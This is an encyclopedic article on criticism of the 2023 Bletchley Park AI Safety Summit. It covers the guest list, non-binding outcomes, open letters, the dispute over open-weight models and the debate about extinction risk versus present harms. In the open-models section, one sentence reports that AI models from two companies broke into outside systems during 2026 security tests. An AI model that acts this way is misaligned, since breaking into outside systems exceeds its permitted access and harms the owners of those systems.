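# Criticism and reception of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

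## What the summit was for and what it agreed

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first global summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Government ministers met AI company executives, academics and people from charities, unions, campaign groups and other civil society organisations. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a joint statement on AI risk, the Bletchley Declaration.

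The summit drew criticism before it opened. Much of the criticism concerned deliberate choices that the organisers had explained publicly, especially the narrow subject and the short guest list.

### Why the government called it

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy, recounts the suggestion. Its publisher, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research body that sent people to the Bletchley summit. No summit took place by the committee's date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister, and public warnings about AI then increased. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from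 AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. All three had met Sunak that month and, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, argued that the UK could lead an international summit.

Their warning was about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This risk clearly concerned Sunak, but it was not his only motive. When he announced the summit on 7 June, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) combined the case for international action with the size of the British AI industry, the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and how quickly the country could act outside the EU.

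Sunak (2023) gave his fullest reasons for the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before it began. He argued that governments needed their own testers because only the companies building advanced models were testing them for safety, and those companies had incentives to build quickly and did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He said Britain would choose "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Because countries did not yet share a view of the risks, he wanted an international statement on them and an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He described losing control of AI altogether as an extreme and unlikely case that nobody needed to lose sleep over, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He thought leaders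 should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were warning of the risk.

### A narrow subject and a small room

The summit's subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) defined for the event as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In late 2023 that mostly meant large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. What counts as frontier AI therefore changes as models improve. Officials also allowed for a few narrow systems, built for a single task, that had dangerous capabilities.

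Within that subject the organisers picked out two kinds of risk, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduced to the public before the event:

- misuse, for example when a model helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack;
- loss of control, when an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions.

In the same introduction, the government said it did not mean to minimise the wider risks of misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. It said other forums were better placed to deal with them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and national policymaking, and that the summit should not duplicate that work. Several of these risks are among what critics would call present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, intrusive surveillance and unfair dismissal by algorithm.

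The UK government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September. It wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, measures that individual organisations should take, areas for joint safety research (including how to evaluate models) and a demonstration of how safe AI could do good. None of the objectives called for new laws, although the second mentioned support for national and international frameworks.

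Matt Clifford, the technology investor who organised the summit with the former diplomat Jonathan Black, expected about 100 people because Bletchley Park is a small venue and he wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Around 150 came. The day before the opening, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page listed the organisations attending: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 from industry and related organisations, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral bodies. For everyone else, there were preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, plus question sessions on X and LinkedIn. An open letter addressed whether this was enough.

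### How China came to be there

Foreign secretary James Cleverly confirmed China's invitation in September, saying that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* (2023) reported that the invitation came shortly after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Members of Sunak's party objected, and his predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, though Beijing was not certain to accept.

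Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that China was willing to talk more with all sides about AI safety and that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI, Reuters reported.

### The two days

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the first day with a speech that recalled the wartime scientists who had worked on the same grounds (Donelan, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). King Charles addressed the summit remotely. Participants then spent most of the day in eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. The chairs' conclusions, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are more varied than the official focus might suggest.

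The first group, which discussed misuse, judged that models of the GPT-4 class made it "slightly easier" for less skilled attackers to do harm, and expected the risk to grow. Another group, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed unpredictable leaps in capability. Its members saw benefits in openly released models, but noted that developers cannot withdraw them after release.

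The group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, agreed that current models posed no existential risk. It found too little evidence to rule out that risk for future models, and it raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development. The fourth risk group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, discussed AI's effects on society. It considered known frontier AI already an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and it wanted governments to involve a wide cross-section of citizens. The programme therefore covered wider harms in one of its four discussions of risk, but only in connection with frontier models.

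On the second day, Sunak convened a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while other ministers met in parallel. The leaders who came to the summit included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. The second day's summaries, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), record particular concern about deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) in the many elections due in 2024.

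### What came out of it

Sunak closed the summit by saying that its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Its five main outcomes differ considerably in who agreed to them and what they committed anyone to do.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". In an earlier passage, the governments also described bias, privacy, fairness and the protection of human rights as critically important. Their agenda was to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies, which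 might differ between countries. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

None of this was binding. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states its commitments with the verbs "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", often qualified by "as appropriate". It sets no penalty for governments that do nothing and imposes no requirements on companies.

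The official text of the Bletchley Declaration lists 29 original signatories: 28 countries, including the UK, and the EU. Some accounts give 27 countries, probably because they count only the UK's guests. LBC's *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks 'early enough'* (2023) describes Sunak hosting representatives from 27 countries, and the advance list of attendees has 27 foreign governments. That list includes New Zealand, which did not join the Declaration until October 2024, and omits Chile, which was an original signatory.

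**Government testing of models.** This agreement had a much smaller membership of ten countries, the EU, and ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China did not take part. The participants accepted that governments had a role in ensuring that someone outside the company tests a frontier model before and after release. Sunak called this a historic agreement in his closing statement, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is loosely worded. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and "plan to" collaborate and share results. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, with no sanction if they did not. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that voluntary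 commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

The UK itself committed to setting up the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. It turned an existing taskforce, which had £100 million of funding, into a permanent government body for testing advanced models. The institute's first job was to build an evaluation process in time for the models due in 2024. The institute was more concrete than a declaration, but its launch placed no legal duty on developers, and it relied on companies' promises to let it test their models before release.

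The governments agreed to support a scientific report reviewing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair the work, with an advisory panel of national representatives. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the review to summarising existing research and expressly excluded policy recommendations.

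South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. Neither commitment specified what the later summits had to decide.

Participants also discussed stronger measures but put them off. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and that in some circumstances developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Participants debated open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some saw particular safety risks in them, while others saw them as a source of innovation and transparency.

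### The same week

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required US developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The order also covered much of what the summit left to other forums, including discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers.

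The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. These came out of the Hiroshima process, which the group had begun earlier that year under Japan's presidency. Participants at Bletchley expected them to be a baseline for frontier developers.

The United States also announced its own AI safety institute, inside its national standards agency. Harris was due to give a speech on American AI policy on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit, and British officials were already telling reporters that the speech would not overshadow their event, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*.

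## Open letters on the guest list and on open AI models

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British bodies coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with about 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

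In the letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and had involved civil society only selectively. They called the summit a "closed door event" focused on speculation about remote existential risks from frontier AI, and objected that the companies building frontier AI were now trying to write the rules. Their examples were all present harms: workers sacked by algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out to a handful of technology companies. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies already used automated decision-making that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

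What they asked for was fairly modest. They did not want Sunak to cancel the summit or to drop frontier AI from it. They wanted the people most exposed to AI harms to have an "equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed, and they argued that tackling today's harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones. (Whether talk of extinction actually distracts people from present harms is an empirical question, which researchers tested later.)

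The signatories included union federations from several continents, human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, and technology groups such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research body critical of the large AI companies. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also named two signatories who had advised the government: Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning.

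Some reports, including the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, list the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as a signatory. This is probably a misreading of the coordinators' press release. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* names only "individuals associated to" the institute. The institute had helped the government run events before the summit and was on the guest list, so its signature would have meant something different from those of individuals associated with it.

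The letter received a lot of press coverage. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), compiled by the letter's coordinators, lists 49 items: 39 online, two from news agencies and eight broadcasts, including the BBC's evening television news. The total somewhat overstates independent coverage, because it seems to count one Associated Press story on three websites. Only about 4,600 people visited the letter's site, so most people who heard of the letter presumably did so through journalists.

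### Who was in the room

The government's list of attending organisations is the best available check on the charge of exclusion. It puts academia and civil society in a single category of 46, which makes civil society look larger than it was. The rough breakdown below separates the two, which takes some judgement, and uses UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) for the split within industry.

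| Type of organisation | Number on the list |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 34 |
| Other industry bodies, such as techUK | 6 |
| Foreign governments | 27 |
| Universities, academies and public research bodies | 26 |
| Think tanks, charities, campaign groups and similar | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 |
| Trade unions | 0 |

DIGIT reported that Matt Clifford, one of the two organisers, had said places would be split roughly equally among ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and "representatives of international civil society". On this count, civil society got about a sixth of the organisations rather than a quarter, and that sixth includes a large funder (Open Philanthropy) and research organisations such as RAND. Amnesty, Liberty and Privacy International are not on the guest list.

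The letter's description of civil society involvement as "selective and limited" is therefore accurate, and unions appear to have been excluded entirely. The claim that large technology companies dominated the event is harder to settle. Companies made up less than a third of the organisations, though half of the industry group came from the United States. But the number of organisations is a poor measure of influence, and the second day's agreement on model testing was between governments and companies, with no comparable role for anyone else.

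Some critics overstated their case. One, writing for PoliticsHome, claimed that no human rights groups were in the room, but the guest list included the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (an intergovernmental body), the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group.

Two organisations that signed the letter, AI Now and Mozilla, also had places at the summit. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, told government leaders and AI executives there that they risked further entrenching "a handful of private actors" whose power came from accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

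Twelve participants and participating organisations signed a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), on or around the evening of the first day. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on AI's effects on society. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then add compulsory independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. They did not think companies should "assign and mark their own homework". They also conceded the outsiders' point that only a small subset of civil society had been invited, and called their own views "the perspectives of a limited few".

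The complaint that the summit was held behind closed doors is easier to confirm. UKTN reported that most of the talks took place in private and that officials kept journalists in a media centre in a separate building, where they had few chances to question anyone.

### The government's defence

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had described an event for a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area", with other opportunities for people to contribute beforehand.

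The UK government answered the charge of exclusion mainly by pointing to those opportunities. It said the programme consisted of 24 events, that ministers attended most of them, and that hundreds of people and organisations took part. The partners included the academies, the Turing Institute, techUK, the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. Officials also held roundtables with investors and think tanks.

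This was a real consultation, but its timing weakens it as a reply to the letter. Officials gathered these views after publishing the summit's five objectives, and they published their summary the day before the summit opened. None of the six partners was a union or a rights group. Officials still recorded several of the critics' concerns, including bias, job losses, the need to hear from the public, and the danger that complicated rules would favour the largest companies. They also reported broad agreement with the summit's focus on frontier risks. It is hard to know how much weight to give either finding, because officials did not ask participants for evidence and a point in the summary might reflect one person's opinion or many people's.

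A better defence of the small guest list came later. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, treat the choice of participants as a trade-off between legitimacy, meaning that people widely recognise a forum as fair and representative, and the ability to agree on anything concrete. A summit open to every country would do well on the first and badly on the second. They propose two tracks:

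- a core group of countries with strong AI industries, research or regulation, with leading AI companies possibly as observers, to negotiate on advanced AI;
- a broader track, with more countries and more varied voices, on how AI can serve the public interest.

They suggest 16 possible members for the core group, including China, the United States and the EU, and acknowledge that a selective membership could look elitist. Their authors include staff of Google DeepMind and of several research bodies that attended Bletchley, and organisers of earlier summits took part in their workshop.

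Their argument is persuasive for negotiations between governments, where each extra party can block or dilute a text. It is less persuasive for the first day at Bletchley, when participants discussed risks in roundtables and the chairs summarized the discussions. A few union delegates would not have prevented agreement there, and the venue ended up holding about 50 more people than Clifford had planned for. The two-track design would not have satisfied the letter's signatories either, because they wanted an equal seat, and under this proposal companies could observe the main negotiation while most of civil society took part in the other track.

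### The case for open models

In the same week, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a statement on open AI models. Its signatories worried that fear of AI would lead governments to favour closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, over open ones.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* argues that openness lets independent researchers study a model's capabilities and harms, helps regulators and the public scrutinise large systems more effectively, and lets new developers enter the market without first training their own model. The signatories call the idea that tight control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They accept that malicious actors can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but reply that the same is true of proprietary technology and that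 wider scrutiny has tended to make technology safer.

The first signatories listed on the statement are an unusual mixture that includes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor; Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led White House work on AI and civil rights; and Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister. Three people from Mistral, a French company that releases open models, also signed, as did Kak, Schaake and others who signed the insiders' communiqué personally or through their organisations. The signatories acknowledged "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", so they took no position in the statement on which models, if any, are too dangerous to publish.

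Many of these people's employers were at Bletchley, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, so their objection had little to do with the guest list. They were concerned about where the discussion might lead, although the summit decided nothing against open models. A week later, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) criticised the summit's reliance on self-regulation and its "nods" towards licensing large language models, which Mozilla expected to concentrate the industry further.

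LeCun made a more personal accusation on the Sunday before the summit. He wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as quoted by Futurism. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape, to their own advantage, the rules meant to restrain them. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun addressed the post to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three senior researchers whose warnings he thought were helping the lobbyists. If the lobbyists succeeded, he predicted, regulation would wipe out open AI and leave a few American and Chinese companies in control.

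Hassabis replied two days later in an interview, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and described three kinds of risk he thought needed attention: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and, further off, the difficulty of controlling AI that outperforms people at every task. He thought it better to start the conversation early than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

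This does not fully answer the charge, because someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still profit from the rules it inspires. But LeCun's argument is open to the same objection, since Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so. An interest in the outcome is therefore not a reason to dismiss only one of the two men.

Later events partly support LeCun. By July 2026 all three executives he named had published proposals for regulating frontier models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported renewed fears of regulatory capture. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to get through a certification process than large laboratories, which already have the lawyers and security teams to do it. But the three executives were asking for outside bodies to test their own models, and Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block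 a release. These proposals go well beyond the voluntary promises made at Bletchley, and would be a burdensome way for the executives' companies to gain an advantage.

### Models that nobody can recall

The main objection to open models, which a roundtable at the summit had noted, is that a developer cannot take them back. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the company can change it, watch for suspicious use or switch it off. People who have downloaded an open model can keep their copies, alter them and pass them on.

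Supporters of openness no longer dispute this. In July 2026 a group of technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. They wrote that released models are "beyond the original developer’s control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They gave no figures for how much defenders gain. By early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Mozilla and Meta. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, even though they mostly sell closed models, while Anthropic did not sign.

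In 2023 the most capable models were closed, so the objection was largely about the future, but it has become more pressing since. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had reached frontier-level performance by the summer of 2026. Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control, though he expected risks from the laboratories' closed models as well. He proposed a standards body to test every frontier model, open or closed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei also wanted compulsory testing, but did not call for a blanket ban on open models.

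In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own servers. The centre added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker more speed, scale and persistence but no new capability.

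Both sides can cite this evidence. Mozilla's signatories were right that criminals can still get access to closed models. Closed models have also caused trouble without criminals involved. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. But a company can cut off a reseller's accounts once it discovers them, and it can stop running a model that misbehaves. Nobody can do either to a copy on an attacker's own computer. How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the tools the attacker already has. In the attacks described in the centre's report, it mostly added convenience. If a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, releasing it even once could be too dangerous, and the benefits to researchers and small companies would have to be very large to justify it.

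### Critics who wanted more on extreme risks

A third group thought the summit was doing too little about the risks that the unions thought it overemphasised. On 30 October a team led by Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, announced an open letter calling for an international AI safety treaty. PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists the treaty's main elements: worldwide limits on the computing power used to train any one model; a large shared laboratory for safety research, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre; and a commission to monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The signatories wanted the summit to set up a working group to draft the treaty, but it did not.

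Some signatories of the treaty letter also took part in the summit. They included Bengio, who left Bletchley as chair of the summit's scientific report; Yi Zeng, who led one of the roundtables; and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, who both attended. The treaty letter and the insiders' communiqué start from different fears, but both describe voluntary commitments by companies as insufficient.

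### How much the signatures count for

Earlier in 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, had collected over 1,300 signatures for a letter calling AI "a transformational force for good not an existential threat to humanity". Mozilla's statement eventually collected 1,821. Such totals are a weak guide to opinion, because signatories select themselves and nobody records who declined. They also don't show whether the signatories understood AI better than the people who disagreed with them.

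The International Trade Union Confederation, which signed the union letter, represents 191 million workers, the European confederation 45 million and the American federation 12.5 million. These totals overlap because national federations belong to international ones. More importantly, a federation's signature is good evidence of its leaders' position but only indirect evidence of what its members think about the summit.

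A signature on an open letter is more informative when it goes against the signer's interests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the 25 companies that first signed the 2026 letter on open models sold access to a closed frontier model. Their support was therefore less informative than that of Google and OpenAI, which did sell such access. Victoria Krakovna's name on the treaty letter also deserves some weight, since she worked at Google DeepMind and the treaty would have limited what her employer could train. So do the names of the civil society participants who criticised the summit that had invited them.

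None of these letters can show that a different guest list would have changed the result. The closest evidence comes from the critics who did attend. Kak made the case against concentrated power directly to leaders and executives on 2 November, but the testing agreement they announced that day still relied on voluntary promises.

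## Present harms and extinction risk: arguments, a citizens' panel and experiments

Critics who thought the summit focused too much on extinction often treated three separate claims as one: that extinction risk from AI is speculative, that discussing it draws attention and money away from present harms, and that discussing it benefits the companies that raise it. Each could be true without the others. For example, a risk can be speculative without distracting anyone from present harms, and a company can profit from a warning that turns out to be correct.

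*Nature*'s editors made versions of all three arguments in June 2023, four months before the summit. Price and Connelly (2023) replied within a month with *Nature and the Machines*, and the philosopher Huw Price later published a version of the reply alone.

### Whether the risk is too speculative

Nature's editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with "serious discussion about actual risks". The contrast is more persuasive as a point about urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes that point in response to the one-sentence statement on extinction, arguing that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the executives who signed the statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments.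 They didn't, so presumably they thought the danger was further off. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that AI could cause mass deaths without being superintelligent, for example through a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole human species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a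 crude upper limit on acceptable risk. People who want to dismiss the danger therefore need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

One objection to this rule is that it would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Price accepts that such figures are judgements with little data behind them, but points out that decision-makers often have nothing better.

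This is a good answer to anyone who wants governments to stop discussing extinction. It also answers much of the argument from urgency, because institutions take years to build and it makes sense to start before the danger arrives. But Price's rule doesn't determine how a government should divide up a two-day summit. A risk can be serious enough to study and still not deserve most of the agenda, especially if ministers can do more about something else.

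### Whether the warnings serve the companies

According to Nature's editors, the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". LeCun expected almost the opposite, that the warnings would lead to more regulation. Perhaps companies could benefit either way, but critics have to say which effect they expect before evidence can count against their theory.

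Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that the warnings caused the investment boom. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made more people worry. They also note that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that telling the public your product might end humanity is a risky way to avoid regulation. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, so the paper does not come from a neutral position.

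Some executives took the other side. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on extinction at Bletchley. Companies' commercial interests also have no bearing on the arguments of academics such as Stuart Russell, whom Price cites as a leading voice on the danger.

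### Whether present harms lose out

The claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms matters most for judging the summit because, if true, the summit's choice of subject was itself harmful. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter make the moral argument in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI harms now. Their examples include data centres that use hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned policymakers against distraction, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe. The same article criticises both camps for failing to describe properly what AI might do to poorer countries.

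Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always a fixed quantity. They point out that Biden's executive order covered present harms, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They think an international summit may reasonably concentrate on a global danger, just as climate summits prioritize warming over habitat loss. They concede that there are trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent extinction.

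Price wants the same institutions to deal with both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about AI now will limit the choices available later. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. This is plausible for some measures, since a regulator with the power to inspect a model could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. It would still have to divide its staff between the two. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recommends that policymakers spend most of their limited time on the more urgent risks while making sure they understand the existential one.

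### Harris at the American embassy

On the summit's first day, Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US Embassy in London (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she called profound threats that demanded global action. She then described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

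Harris was using "existential" in a different sense from the researchers who worry about human extinction. Losing health cover can ruin a person's life, but it does not threaten humanity, and a term that covered both kinds of harm would not distinguish between them. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the wordplay, because a government can have a duty to prevent serious harm to individuals without claiming that the harm is as large as a catastrophe.

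Harris also announced that ten philanthropic foundations had made an initial commitment of $200 million to work on present harms, including workers' rights, transparency and preventing discrimination. She called voluntary promises by companies an initial step and said that, without strong oversight, some firms choose profit over their customers' wellbeing. The foundations' commitment is slight evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since it came in the week when extinction was getting the most attention, though they might have made it anyway.

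### The AI Fringe

Many of the people who wanted a broader discussion went to the AI Fringe, a week of public events from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library in London. The first two days were about widening the conversation and defining AI safety in practice. Wednesday covered biology, culture and climate, Thursday covered work, law and democracy, and Friday was about what should come next (Smith, 2023, *AI Fringe*).

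The AI Fringe was independent of the summit but not a protest against it. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran it with partners from industry, universities and civil society. The 24 partners listed in the AI Fringe report included Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays, as well as Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work. Several partners, such as techUK and the British Academy, had also helped the government with its events before the summit.

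Civil society contributors to the report criticised the new AI Safety Institute for concentrating on advanced models. They wanted it to also study AI in hospitals, workplaces and public services, including systems the government was already using to advise people on pensions and tax. One institution can handle both kinds of risk, but only if ministers give it that job.

The distraction complaint also came from business. In the industry chapter, edited by the British AI company Faculty, contributors criticised a "binary AI hype and doom narrative" and said that talk of exceptional future scenarios distracted from AI's effects on daily life. They had a commercial reason to prefer a calmer discussion, because they wanted more people to adopt AI and thought public trust would help. The chapter summarises several contributors' views, so they can't be attributed to DeepMind or any other single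 partner.

The Fringe also had problems with access. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* criticised it for inviting mostly businesses and non-profits and leaving out the wider public. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) recounts that Linda Bonyo, who founded the Lawyers Hub in Kenya, described her journey to get into the UK and asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get a visa.

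At a separate event on 31 October, the AI and Society Forum, Connected by Data ran a 45-minute workshop asking people what they would have put on the Bletchley agenda. Freeguard explains in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that the organisers started with 12 challenges from a parliamentary committee, including existential risk. Participants found these too focused on things rather than people. They added their own and voted for five themes that were not on the committee's list, namely people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth.

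Their proposals included citizens' juries, computing power as a basic utility, a human rights framework for AI and a treaty on regulatory standards. These are more ambitious than anything governments agreed at Bletchley, and the workshop had no time to consider how China and the United States might both accept them. The workshop is useful mainly as a record of what critics wanted to discuss. Participants had chosen to attend a forum for critics, so their votes are not evidence of how popular those subjects were elsewhere.

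### The People's Panel on AI

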